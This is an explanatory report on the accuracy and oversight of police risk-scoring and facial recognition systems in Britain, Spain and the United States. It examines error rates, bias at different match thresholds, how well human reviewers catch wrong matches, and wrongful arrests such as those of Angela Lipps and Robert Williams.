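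But another comment suggests that a list can matter even when the people using it don't trust it. A member of staff said they knew of girls who suffered criminal exploitation but did not come up in the results, and added, "we don't talk about them cause they don't fit". If staff use a list to choose which children to discuss at a meeting, a child who isn't on it may lose help even if no one consciously relies on her score. Davies himself sees a risk that staff will follow the computer instead of using their own judgement. Debbie Watson, a University of Bristol professor who has studied the project since 2022, believes that using the scores seriously affected some young people.

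To test Davies's claim, a researcher would need to know what score each child had on a given date, who saw it and what they decided. The researcher could then compare children in similar circumstances who had different scores. If staff ignored the scores, children with high scores should have received no more help than similar children with lower ones.

The records for this comparison seem to be missing. Social Finance's reviewers couldn't find the source code or the variables, which they wanted for their own tests. Without them, nobody can rebuild the models and recalculate a child's score. Replies to public records requests suggest that neither the council nor the police recorded why they abandoned the models. Case files may show what help a child received, but if a file doesn't mention the score, the social worker could have ignored it or acted on it without saying so. Children the models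 missed are even harder to trace, because a low score may have meant that nobody opened a file.

The claim that staff didn't rely on the scores is plausible, but it rests mainly on the word of people who had reason to want it to be true. Like researchers, parents whose child received an unexpected visit, or no visit, probably can't find out whether a score was responsible.

### How accurate were the police's other models?

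Avon and Somerset Police did keep performance figures for some of their other models, and released more than 36,000 scores covering 13 models between 2017 and 2024. WIRED asked Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms, to review them. Eticas found that most of the models had low precision. A model for predicting burglars had a precision below 10% for more than three years.

The force replied that it had chosen not to deploy some of its models, including the burglary one, and that its automated audit had kept using a static file that nobody had deleted. If so, those wrong flags harmed no one. The reply also casts some doubt on the figure, because the old predictions in the file would probably become less accurate over time. The poor results matter most for the models that officers used, and the performance figures alone don't show which these were.

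Low precision also results partly from trying to predict something rare, but rarity can't easily explain the sharp shifts Eticas also found in the figures for several models. Eticas called these shifts untypical of well-governed models in operational use. Such sudden changes can mean that someone has altered the data or the code, as the police did with the children's models.

The latest figures concern the Offender Management App, which the force designed to hold data on around 300,000 people. According to audit data from July 2025, its model flags only one in three of the people who go on to offend, and one in four of the people it flags do not offend. If 900 of the people with scores went on to offend, the model would flag 300 of them and miss 600, and it would also flag 100 people who didn't offend.

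This precision is far higher than the burglary model's. One reason may be that offending is much more common among the people the app scores. The force told one man that he had a profile but no score because police hadn't linked him to an offence in the past two years, which suggests that the model covers people with a fairly recent record. The feedback loop described for patrols could also explain part of the apparent success, if officers watch people with high scores more closely and so detect more of their offences.

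The man without a score is John Pegram, who leads a police accountability group in Bristol. A court convicted him of assault after he struck an officer in the face at a protest in 2017, although the officer conceded that it appeared to be an accident. When Pegram asked in early 2024 how the police were using his data, they refused to say. Months later, after he had hired solicitors, they confirmed that he was on the app, but they didn't tell him until 2025 that he had no score. He still doesn't know what other data the app holds about him, and in July 2025 his lawyers told the force that he intended to bring a legal challenge. If someone with a lawyer has to wait this long to learn whether he has a score, few people are likely to discover and correct a wrong one.

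The force's internal checks were also weak. It supplied a screenshot of a "bias check app" that compared the average scores of white people and people of colour and found no significant difference. Eticas objected that this did not test for discriminatory outcomes. Suppose everyone in one group scores 50, while half of another group scores 20 and the other half scores 80. Both groups average 50, but a threshold of 70 would flag half of the second group and nobody in the first.

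The force says on its website that a dedicated ethics group reviews every data science project, but the group has never met. According to the force, this is because no model has raised potential ethical issues. The force also says that a police expert reviews each model before deployment, and that it updates or turns off models that develop problems. It is now looking for an independent party to review its models.

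### How Spain decides which women to protect

Spain's VioGén system, which began in July 2007, assesses the risk to women who have suffered violence from a partner or former partner. A wrong score can directly affect a woman's protection. By January 2025, police had used the system for more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women, according to the Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which sets out the current rules.

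The investigating officer, never the victim, fills in a form about risk factors, marking each one as yes, no or not known. The officer must try to check the information with several sources, such as the suspect, witnesses, relatives and documents, and leave as few answers as possible marked "not known". The software then rates the risk as low, medium, high or extreme. Officers can repeat the assessment as new information arrives, but they must produce the final version for the court within 72 hours.

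Martinez, Garcia and colleagues describe the method behind the version of VioGén that police used until 2024. It used classical statistics rather than AI, and a closed list of risk factors, to estimate the chance of any new act of gender violence, from a breach of a court order to a physical attack. A second scale, added in 2019, used some of the same factors to assess the risk of very serious or lethal violence. VioGén-2 has been in use since October 2024, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025) from Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy.

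After seeing the software's result, an officer can raise the risk level if they notice signs of danger that the form doesn't cover. The rules don't provide for lowering it. An override can therefore correct a false negative but not a false positive, which makes sense for a system meant to protect people.

A Spanish court case shows the danger of letting officers lower the risk level. In September 2020 the National Court ruled against the Interior Ministry over the Civil Guard's inadequate protection of a woman who had reported her husband. VioGén had rated her risk as low. Officers lowered it to "no apreciado", meaning that they saw no particular risk, without further inquiries, according to del Pozo Pérez (2023). The software may already have underestimated the danger, and the officers' change made the rating less accurate.

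How often officers now raise a level is much less clear. The ministry's monthly statistics show how many cases are at each level, but not how many an officer moved there. Spain in English's *Spain overhauls 'VioGén' programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025) mentions a New York Times investigation that found heavy police reliance on the system. That finding is consistent with a low override rate but doesn't provide a figure. In US federal supervision of offenders, Flores found that nearly all overrides raised the risk level, even though officers there have wider discretion to depart from the score. An override rate for Spain still wouldn't show whether officers raise the level for the women who are actually in danger, which is the more important question.

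### What happens after a low score

Each VioGén risk level requires officers to apply certain protection measures immediately, and they can add others. While a case is active and nothing new happens, they must reassess it within 72 hours if the risk is extreme, within seven days if it is high and within 30 days if it is medium. They must also agree a personal safety plan with the woman. If the answers suggest an unusually high chance of very serious or lethal violence, the system flags the case and recommends that the court arrange a further expert assessment.

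The Spanish Interior Ministry's *Datos estadísticos* (2026) gives the following numbers for 31 May 2026. They include no active cases from Catalonia or the Basque Country.

| Risk level | Active cases | Share of active cases | Flagged for very serious or lethal violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 87,005 | 84.5% | None |
| Medium | 14,736 | 14.3% | 11,574 |
| High | 1,168 | 1.1% | 1,109 |
| Extreme | 28 | under 0.1% | 28 |
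| Total | 102,937 | 100% | 12,711 |

The system applies the flag only at medium risk or above, so a woman at the low level gets neither the stronger police measures nor the recommendation for a further assessment. If her score is wrong, she depends on an officer or a later assessment to raise it.

Partners or former partners killed 48 women in Spain in 2025, according to the Equality Ministry's *Principales datos Diciembre 2025* (2025). This total covers killings whether or not the woman had gone to the police. The Interior Ministry's monthly statistics don't show how many of the women had a low VioGén score before their deaths, so we can't use them to calculate how often the system underestimates the risk to women who are later killed.

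The ministry has acknowledged that low ratings can be misleading. Until the 2025 rules, VioGén had a fifth level, "no apreciado", which was supposed to mean a risk no greater than that of the general population. The ministry abolished it partly because some women rated at that level were later assaulted, sometimes seriously. The lowest level is now "low", which is defined as carrying some additional risk. The new name may prevent false reassurance, but it doesn't help police identify which of the 87,005 cases are dangerous.

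Doing so would be extremely difficult because killings are so rare. If all 48 women killed in 2025 had been among the 12,711 cases with a flag, only about one flag in 265 would have been followed by a killing. The true share must be lower, since some of the women had probably never reported their partners and more cases receive flags over a year than are open on a single day. The other flags still have value. They also warn of serious violence short of killing, and some women may be alive because police acted on them.

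The same arithmetic explains why a woman can be killed after receiving a low score even if the system works well. If the risk of death at the low level were one in 10,000 a year (an invented figure), about nine of these women would die each year. One such death wouldn't prove that the score was wrong. To judge the system, an evaluator would need the scores of all the women who died and of a comparable group who survived.

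Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, reaches a similar conclusion about the earlier version of VioGén. She led a University of València team that examined it, mostly using information available by November 2022. The team found it good at identifying low risk, in the sense that the great majority of women rated low risk suffered no further assault. High ratings were less reliable, because many of the women who received them suffered no further assault either. Police protection probably prevented some of the predicted assaults, but the system's managers also accept many false positives to avoid leaving women in danger without protection.

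Martínez Garay's team considers this acceptable for police protection, which barely affects the rights of the accused men. It would be much harder to justify if judges used the scores automatically to impose restrictions on those men. The team found no sign that judges generally did this but expected courts to use the scores more in future.

The team also found signs that VioGén protected women born outside Spain less well against both new assaults and killings, but it treats this result with caution because the data were incomplete. One possible explanation is that officers learn less about these women's circumstances, for instance because of a language barrier, and so mark more risk factors as "not known". If the difference is real, a good average result for low scores would hide a higher risk among low-scored women born outside Spain.

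### Scores built on bad data

Data problems also made scores unreliable outside Bristol. An earlier British project, the National Data Analytics Solution, trained a model called Most Serious Violence on data from two police forces to estimate who would commit a gun or knife crime within two years. Early tests put its accuracy in the high 70s per cent, but a coding error in the definition of the training data had inflated that figure. According to Futurism, the true accuracy was below 20%. Officials also concluded that they couldn't use the available data to identify a useful point to intervene before someone's first such offence.

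Police never used the model, so the error wasted money and time but led to no visits or stops. Bristol differed mainly in timing, because social workers, police and schools there had access to the scores for years before the council gave up on them. But a check before deployment would not have been enough in Bristol. The models got worse when the police changed the data, so someone needed to test them again at that point.

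The Chicago police's Strategic Subject List scored people by their risk of involvement in a shooting. A 2019 study from New York University's AI Now Institute listed Chicago among the places where inaccurate or falsified records had gone into the data for forecasting programs. An officer who sees only a score cannot detect a false record behind it. An analyst might, but only if the system shows which records raised the score and the analyst has time to look them up.

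Wilding and Burgess recall that Durham Constabulary, in north-east England, faced criticism for using sociodemographic data to predict reoffending. Its model, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), advised custody officers. A score that uses such data can be wrong because the suspect differs from other people in similar circumstances. A custody officer may know that the suspect is different, but would have to be willing to set the score aside.

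### When a score prompts a stop

In the United States, software has gone further and selected drivers for officers to pull over. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the US Border Patrol scans its records from automated number-plate readers for driving patterns it considers suspicious. Laperruque (2026) explains in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* that the system flags vehicles with these patterns so that officers can stop them. In effect, it gives each driver a risk score based on where and when they have travelled.

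In September 2025 an officer stopped a woman on a road trip through several states and told her that her driving pattern had been flagged as suspicious. The officer claimed to be from the FBI, so the practice may extend beyond the Border Patrol. The American Civil Liberties Union has also collected examples of stops based on driving patterns in California, Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin. According to 404 Media, a technology news site, teams at the Department of Homeland Security flag people for stops and searches because of their financial activity.

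Officers can't easily check these flags before they stop a car. A long detour could mean smuggling, a visit to a relative or a wrong turn, and the plate reader records the same journey in each case. Officers may learn the reason by stopping the car, but the stop itself harms an innocent driver. Because almost all drivers are innocent, most flagged cars could be carrying nothing illegal even if the false positive rate is low.

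Officers may also act on a score without understanding it. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses ELITE, software from Palantir, to build files on people it may deport and assign confidence scores to their addresses. A deportation officer testified in 2025 that a raid had been based on a lead from ELITE, but said he didn't know what data the software used to make its recommendations. He could therefore hardly have judged whether the address was likely to be right.

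Nobody outside these agencies can say how often driving-pattern flags are wrong. Laperruque points out that in the stops he describes, the real reason emerged only because drivers asked questions or the case reached court. Officers had used "parallel construction", which means giving a different justification for a stop and hiding the original one. If an officer finds nothing and records only a traffic violation, the stop won't appear in any count of the software's false positives.

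## Can a human reviewer catch a wrong match?

A person reviewing a face search is better placed to catch an error than an officer who receives a risk score, because the reviewer can compare the photographs. But people are poor at comparing photographs of strangers, and the software makes this harder by returning the strangers who look most like the suspect. In experiments, reviewers catch some wrong matches and accept many others.

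### How a face search works

Police start with a probe image, a picture of the person they want to identify. It often comes from a security camera, phone or doorbell. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the software then finds the face in the picture, turns its features into a set of numbers called a template, and compares this with the templates of the photographs in a database, producing a similarity score for each.

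Two settings determine which photographs appear on the candidate list that the reviewer sees. One is the maximum number of candidates, and the other is the threshold, the lowest score that counts as a possible match.

UK forces search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the search software, a specially trained operator compares the software's candidate matches with the probe image. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and considers the other evidence.

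A similarity score is not a probability, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance that the candidate is the suspect. Different programs also use different scales, some of which run into the thousands. The chance that the candidate is the suspect also depends on whether the suspect is in the database at all, which a reviewer can't tell from the score.

### Why a search finds lookalikes

Suppose a burglar has never been arrested, so the database has no photograph of him. The software still compares his face with all 19 million photographs, and one of them will have the highest score. If the force has set no threshold, the operator receives a full list of candidates, all of them wrong. A threshold removes them all only if no photograph looks enough like him to reach it.

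That becomes less likely as the database grows. If each photograph of a stranger has a chance *q* of passing the threshold, the chance that at least one of *N* photographs passes is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

Suppose *q* is one in ten million. A search of 180,000 photographs would then return a lookalike about 2% of the time, and a search of 19 million about 85% of the time. The closest lookalike in the larger database will usually also resemble the person more. The real increase is probably less steep, because some faces have many more lookalikes than others.

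Police still have good reason to want a large database, since it is more likely to contain the offender and its size does little to stop the software from finding him. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, describe a US government test in which leading algorithms searched 1.6 million police photographs. The algorithms put the right person among the top ten candidates in 80% to 97% of cases, and the size of the database typically made only a modest difference. Those accuracy figures are from 2014 and are now out of date, but lookalikes are still a problem.

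### What the UK tests found

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the Home Office published in December 2025, measures the errors of the facial recognition software used in the Police National Database. The laboratory photographed 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets, then searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people.

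In 3,513 of the searches, the database contained another photograph of the same person. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three. The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, so any candidate above the threshold was a wrong match. The results depended heavily on the threshold.

| Share of searches | Threshold 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
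|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person in the database:** right person returned | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| **Person not in the database:** wrong person returned | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Asian people | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| Black people | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| White people | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
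| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the rate of false matches for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people. The exact ratio means little, because the rate for white people probably comes from a single false match and its standard error is as large as the rate itself. But the gap was also large at 0.7, where false matches were common.

A high threshold produces a different disparity, in how often the software finds people who are in the database. At 0.9 it returned no wrong candidates, but it found 98% of the Asian people, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people in the database.

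The person at risk from a false match is the lookalike in the database, who usually has the same sex and ethnic group as the suspect, so the overall harm depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results using the mix of sex and ethnicity among people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.7, white men made up 29% of the top-ranked wrong candidates, more than any other group, because they account for about 69% of arrests in the groups tested. Black women made up 9% of the wrong candidates but about 1% of arrests.

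Real searches are harder than those in the test. The photographers retook blurred pictures, which a shop's camera can't do. The Police National Database also holds about 100 times as many photographs as the test database, so searching it probably returns wrong candidates more often at the same threshold.

### Who chooses the threshold, and who deals with the result?

The Home Office and police chiefs have refused to say what threshold forces use. But the Home Office says that at the operational setting, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. In the laboratory's test, reaching that rate required a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. The gap between ethnic groups appears at these settings.

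According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced it. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month.

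The figures don't show how many of the missing candidates were right, so it is hard to say how much the forces had lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of the true matches. Blurred images probably produce lower scores, so forces may have lost a larger share. In any case, lowering the threshold again meant operators had to sort many more true matches from lookalikes.

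The planned replacement, from the company Idemia, made no errors on the same set of images across a range of thresholds in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). But 3,914 searches without a false match are still compatible with a true false-match rate of up to about one in 1,300, and the rate could be higher because the searches reused the same 401 faces. A perfect score also can't show how the software would cope with worse images or a larger database. When the Information Commissioner's Office audited several forces, the police were still using the older software, which dates from 2020, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*.

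For now, the government relies on people to catch the older software's mistakes. The Home Office says visual checks by a trained operator and an investigating officer reduce the risk that police investigate the wrong person. It also says officers must always look for corroboration, but in a 2026 inspection HMICFRS found that some less experienced investigators didn't always understand this (*Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*). The laboratory didn't test whether operators correct the software's bias, which it considered outside its scope. The best evidence on how well people catch wrong matches comes from experiments elsewhere.

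### How well people judge a candidate list

White, Dunn and colleagues tested people on candidate lists from Australian passport checks. Software had made each list by searching more than a million passport photographs for the eight that looked most like the applicant. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that none of the faces matched.

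In the first experiment, 36 students judged 300 lists each. They gave the right answer for 45% of the lists for adults, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. Someone who answered "none of them" every time would have scored 50%, because half the lists did not include the applicant. The students scored lower, so they must have picked a face from those lists more often than they found the applicant in the others, which means more than half of the faces they picked were wrong.

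The second experiment included people who did this work for a living, and gave everyone 18 seconds per list.

| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review applications | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport staff checked an average of 60 candidate lists a day at work, but they did no better than untrained people, and length of service made no difference. The examiners did much better, mainly because they picked fewer wrong faces. They overlooked the applicant about as often as everyone else. Avoiding wrong faces is the right skill for a police reviewer, whose most harmful mistake is to accept a lookalike. But there were only seven examiners, so the size of their advantage is uncertain, and the study can't show whether it came from training or natural ability. Individual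 scores among the passport staff and examiners ranged from 20% to 85%.

Describing UK police operators as "specially trained" therefore gives little indication of how accurate they are. They could perform like the passport staff, who had received some training, or like the examiners. A force could find out by giving its operators a similar test.

The experiment was harder than police work in some ways and easier in others. The photographs of adults were almost ten years apart on average, and an operator on a serious case can take much longer than 18 seconds. But passport photographs have to meet strict quality standards, which few stills from a security camera would meet. In most real passport checks, the list contains no match, and other laboratory work suggests that people become worse at spotting a target when it is rare.

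A longer list also gives even a careful reviewer more chances to make a mistake. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and wrongly accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs. If a reviewer had the same 14% chance of accepting each of eight wrong faces, and judged each independently, they would accept at least one on about 70% of lists.

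### How the software's verdict affects the reviewer

By listing a face as a candidate, the software also suggests that it may be a match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how much such suggestions affect people's judgements. They gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces to compare and analysed the answers of the 343 who had also judged some pairs of celebrities correctly. One group saw only the faces. The others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and were told that the label came from a computer or from another human. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest.

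| Label on the pair | True matches accepted | False matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

Volunteers needed less resemblance to accept a match when the faces were labelled "same person", so they accepted a few more true matches and noticeably more false ones. The labels made no clear difference to how well volunteers could tell the faces apart.

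A face recognition algorithm's verdict may influence a reviewer more when part of the face is hidden, as it often is in pictures of a crime. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that an algorithm's verdict swayed people more when the faces were masked.

Advice from a face recognition system can improve people's accuracy overall and still mislead them. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people to judge 78 pairs of faces, first alone and then after seeing the verdict of a simulated face recognition system. The participants knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its advice raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have done better to accept every verdict.

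They fell short because they rejected some of the system's correct verdicts and adopted some of its mistakes. On the six pairs that the system got wrong, their accuracy dropped after they saw its verdict. People who had described their first answer as a guess switched from the right answer to the system's wrong one about a third of the time, compared with 7% for those who had felt certain.

The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds, and participants couldn't look at them again after seeing the aid's verdict. Because a police operator can look again, the experiment may exaggerate how often an operator would adopt the aid's mistake. But Hua and colleagues say that earlier experiments, including work by Carragher and Hancock, showed the same overall pattern, in which people with an accurate aid did better than people without one but worse than the aid alone.

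This suggests that another look at the same photographs is a weak check on good software. Police still have reason to review a match before acting on it. The participants had only the two faces, while an investigator may know that the candidate is much too tall or was in prison on the day of the crime.

Fingerprint examiners also work from candidate lists. White, Dunn and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Itiel Dror and others on how information from an automated fingerprint system can bias the experts who use it. The order of the list is one such piece of information, since the software puts the candidate it scored highest at the top. The passport experiments couldn't measure how order affects face reviewers, because the researchers shuffled the eight photographs. In practice, reviewers usually see candidates in rank order.

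### What a review adds

The value of a review depends on how many candidates were correct to begin with. Suppose software sends a reviewer 1,000 candidates, each from a different search, and 20% are correct. If the reviewer accepts 80% of the correct candidates and 30% of the wrong ones, they will accept 160 of the 200 correct candidates and 240 of the 800 wrong ones. Only 40% of the 400 accepted matches are correct.

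In general, let *p* be the chance that a candidate is correct before the review, *h* the share of true matches that reviewers accept and *f* the share of false matches that they accept. The chance that an accepted match is correct is:

*ph* ÷ (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table shows the result when *h* is 80%.

| Correct before the review (*p*) | *f* = 10% | *f* = 30% | *f* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
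| 50% | 89% | 73% | 57% |
| 20% | 67% | 40% | 25% |
| 5% | 30% | 12% | 7% |

Review helps in every case because reviewers accept true matches more often than false ones. But a review that raises the share of correct matches from 20% to 40% still leaves most of the accepted matches wrong, and it discards a fifth of the true matches.

We can apply the same formula to the rates from Howard and colleagues' volunteers, assuming a 20% chance that a match is correct before review. A match the reviewer accepts then has a 48% chance of being correct if the reviewer saw no label, and 42% if it was labeled "same person". The review is less useful with the label but still helps.

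Nobody has published *p*, the share of top candidates who are correct, for UK police searches. It depends on the software, the image, the threshold and the share of suspects who are in the database. If half of all suspects were in the database, the National Physical Laboratory's error rates at a threshold of 0.7 imply that 1,000 searches would return about 499 right people and 163 lists with only wrong ones, so about 75% of the top candidates would be correct. If only a tenth were in the database, the figures would be about 100 and 293, and only 25% would be correct, but the reviewer would see the same kind of list.

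### Why lookalikes are hard to reject

Measuring *f* with random pairs of strangers and then applying the result to a face search would be a mistake. Most random strangers look nothing like each other, so reviewers reject those pairs easily. In a face search, the software has already removed those easy cases and kept the people who most resemble the suspect.

The passport experiments support this. People made about as many errors on lists without the applicant as on lists that included the applicant. The long gap between photographs couldn't explain the errors on lists without the applicant, because those lists had no older photograph of the applicant to recognise. White, Dunn and colleagues concluded that faces that software chose from an enormous database were easier to mistake for the applicant than faces chosen by hand for earlier experiments.

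Participants also did slightly better with non-white applicants, scoring 52% compared with 48% for white ones. Similar studies have found the opposite. One possible reason is that about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more white faces to choose from and found closer lookalikes. The result is only suggestive, because the researchers hadn't designed the study to test it.

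Howard and colleagues point out that people and software both judge facial features, so a reviewer may make the same mistake as the software. Number plate cameras don't have this problem, because a person checking the plate can usually see that the camera has misread a B as an 8.

Better software could therefore make the human check less useful even as it reduces the total number of errors. Suppose a new program raises *p* to 90%, but the remaining wrong candidates are such close lookalikes that reviewers accept 60% of them. With *h* still at 80%, an accepted match is correct 92% of the time. The review has raised precision only two percentage points above what the software achieves alone, and has rejected a fifth of the true matches. A force might still want the review, because each wrong match it stops could spare someone an arrest.

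### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer can catch some of the lookalikes that the first one accepts. With the same 1,000 candidates, 200 of them correct, a reviewer who accepts 80% of true matches and 30% of false ones leaves 160 correct and 240 wrong candidates. If a second reviewer judges those independently, with the same error rates, 128 correct and 72 wrong ones remain. The share that is correct rises from 40% to 64%.

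But a second reviewer who knows that a colleague has accepted the match is no longer judging it independently. Suppose this knowledge leads the reviewer to accept 90% of the remaining true matches and 60% of the false ones (invented figures). Then 144 correct and 144 wrong candidates remain, so the second review raises the share of correct candidates from 40% to only 50%.

Howard and colleagues' experiment suggests that a colleague's verdict has this kind of effect, although their volunteers' judgments shifted much less than in this example. Labels that supposedly came from a human influenced the volunteers as much as labels from a computer, even though 18% of those asked said they didn't trust other people to identify a person, compared with 8% for a computer.

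In the UK procedure, the investigating officer is the second reviewer and receives an image only after the operator has confirmed a match, so the officer already knows what the operator decided. The officer may also know about the crime and have other reasons to suspect the candidate. Those reasons could help the officer reach the right conclusion, but they make the visual comparison less independent.

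Hiding the first verdict would solve only part of the problem, because both reviewers would still be looking at a face that the software chose for its resemblance to the suspect. Howard and colleagues describe earlier research on people judging faces in pairs. Pairs did better than individuals, but they either did no better than their better member or fell short of what two people with independent errors should achieve.

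## How does a wrong match become an arrest?

A reviewer who accepts a lookalike harms no one until an investigator acts on the lead. Often a witness also views a line-up and a judge signs a warrant before the arrest. These people can obtain information the software lacked, such as where the suspect was on the day of the crime. In the best-documented wrongful arrests, nobody used that information until the suspect was in custody, and some of the earlier checks consisted of looking at the same face again.

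### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In the spring of 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from bank accounts, and police in Fargo, North Dakota, reviewed the surveillance footage. Police in West Fargo, a separate city, were investigating a similar fraud. They ran the suspects' fake identity cards through their facial recognition software, Ratanpal (2026) reported for MPR News. The software, Clearview AI, searches billions of pictures, many of them copied from the internet (A&E, 2026). It pointed to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota.

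Other accounts of the search differ. WITN's *Grandmother says she was wrongfully put in jail for a crime* (2026), which draws on Lipps's fundraising page, says police searched with the surveillance footage. FindLaw quotes Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, describing "an AI function through the North Dakota State Intelligence Center". The account involving West Fargo's software and the fake cards is probably right, because Zibolski gave it himself when he reviewed the case in March 2026.

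A search with a fake card finds people who resemble the picture on the card. The results are evidence about the woman at the bank counter only if the card shows her own face.

West Fargo police said they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own fraud case, and they never did, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KQ2. Fargo police went further with the same lead. A detective looked at Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures, and wrote in court documents that she appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle, PPC Land reports. Nobody from the department contacted her. On 1 July a North Dakota judge signed a warrant, and on 14 July US Marshals arrested her in front of four children she was looking after.

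She faced four counts of theft and four of unauthorised use of personal identifying information, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). The case collapsed after her lawyer produced bank records showing that she was making purchases in Tennessee when police believed she was committing fraud in North Dakota.

### How long did she spend in jail?

Reports of her time in custody range from four months to nearly six. Most of the disagreement disappears once the dates are set out.

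| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since arrest |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July | Arrest in Tennessee | 0 |
| About 30 October | Transfer to North Dakota | 108 |
| 19 December | First substantive police interview | 158 |
| 24 December | Release | 163 |

The interview date and the figure of 108 days in a Tennessee jail come from Particle.news' *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months*. WITN's "four months" and Reason's "almost four months" round up the Tennessee figure, and CNN's "over three months" covers the same period. The total time in jail was about five months and ten days, so Ratanpal's "more than five months" is accurate, but the "nearly six months" in Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* is slightly too high. Reason says the case ended on Christmas Eve, but The Jerusalem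 Post says prosecutors dropped the charges the day before.

Lipps spent about two-thirds of this time in Tennessee, where nobody was examining the evidence against her. Courts that handle extradition between US states generally ask only whether the prisoner is the person named in the warrant, and leave the question of guilt to the state that issued it. Lipps was that person. She was held without bail in Tennessee and couldn't argue her case until she reached North Dakota, where another seven weeks passed before the interview. She says she lost her home, car and dog.

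### What Fargo police could have checked

Fargo police first defended the arrest. MPR News' *Fargo crime suspect says AI face recognition software failed* (2026) reported their position that it was based on more than the software's match. The detective also made a comparison, but it added very little, because Lipps's licence and social media pictures show the same face that the software had already picked out for resembling the suspect. Body type and hairstyle are slightly better evidence, since a face search doesn't select for them directly, but a great many women share both. CNN found it unclear what other evidence had tied Lipps to the crimes.

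Before an arrest, police can get bank and phone records without telling the suspect. This avoids the risk of a phone call, which could lead a real fraudster to flee or destroy evidence. The frauds took place on known dates and Lipps lived more than 1,200 miles away, so her card payments were an obvious place to look. A real fraudster would probably have left some trace of the journey, such as a flight, a hotel bill or a phone connecting to a mast in Fargo, so finding none would have been a warning.

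The judge who signed the warrant could also have asked what connected Lipps to Fargo besides her appearance. But a judge normally sees only what the police put in the application, and cannot easily find out that a detective never requested the bank records.

On 24 March 2026, six days after the MPR News report, Zibolski said that his department had made mistakes in the investigation and the arrest. Ratanpal describes this as an apology, while Reason's headline says that the police refused to apologise. The Jerusalem Post quotes Zibolski as saying, "We're happy to acknowledge when we make errors, and we've made a few", so Ratanpal and Reason may just disagree about whether admitting a mistake counts as apologising. Particle.news' *Wrongful Arrest After AI Match Prompts Fargo Police Policy Shift* reports that Fargo now bars its officers from using West Fargo's Clearview results and will train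 them to handle facial recognition leads. Prosecutors dismissed the charges "without prejudice", so they could in principle bring them again.

### Detroit and Jacksonville

The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in January 2020 was the first of these cases to become widely known. Someone had stolen watches from a shop in October 2018, and the Michigan State Police ran a poor-quality still from the shop's camera through their software. Kashmir Hill of the New York Times reported in 2024 that the search returned 243 photographs, with Williams's old driving licence picture ninth on the list. An analyst decided it was the best match and sent it to a Detroit detective.

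The software had ranked eight other photographs above Williams's, so the analyst's choice mattered as much as the ranking. The document the analyst sent carried a warning that it was only an investigative lead, not probable cause for an arrest, which is the legal standard for a US warrant. The detective followed up, as the warning implied he should, by putting Williams's picture in a line-up of six photographs and showing it to a security contractor for the shop. She picked him out, but she had never seen the thief in person. She had watched the same video that was used for the software search.

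A judge then approved a warrant. Williams alleged in his lawsuit that the application didn't mention that the image was of poor quality or that the contractor was not an eyewitness. Police arrested him in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. He later worked out that he had been driving home from work at the time of the theft, and had posted a video from the car. Detroit settled the lawsuit in 2024 and agreed to new rules on face searches and line-ups.

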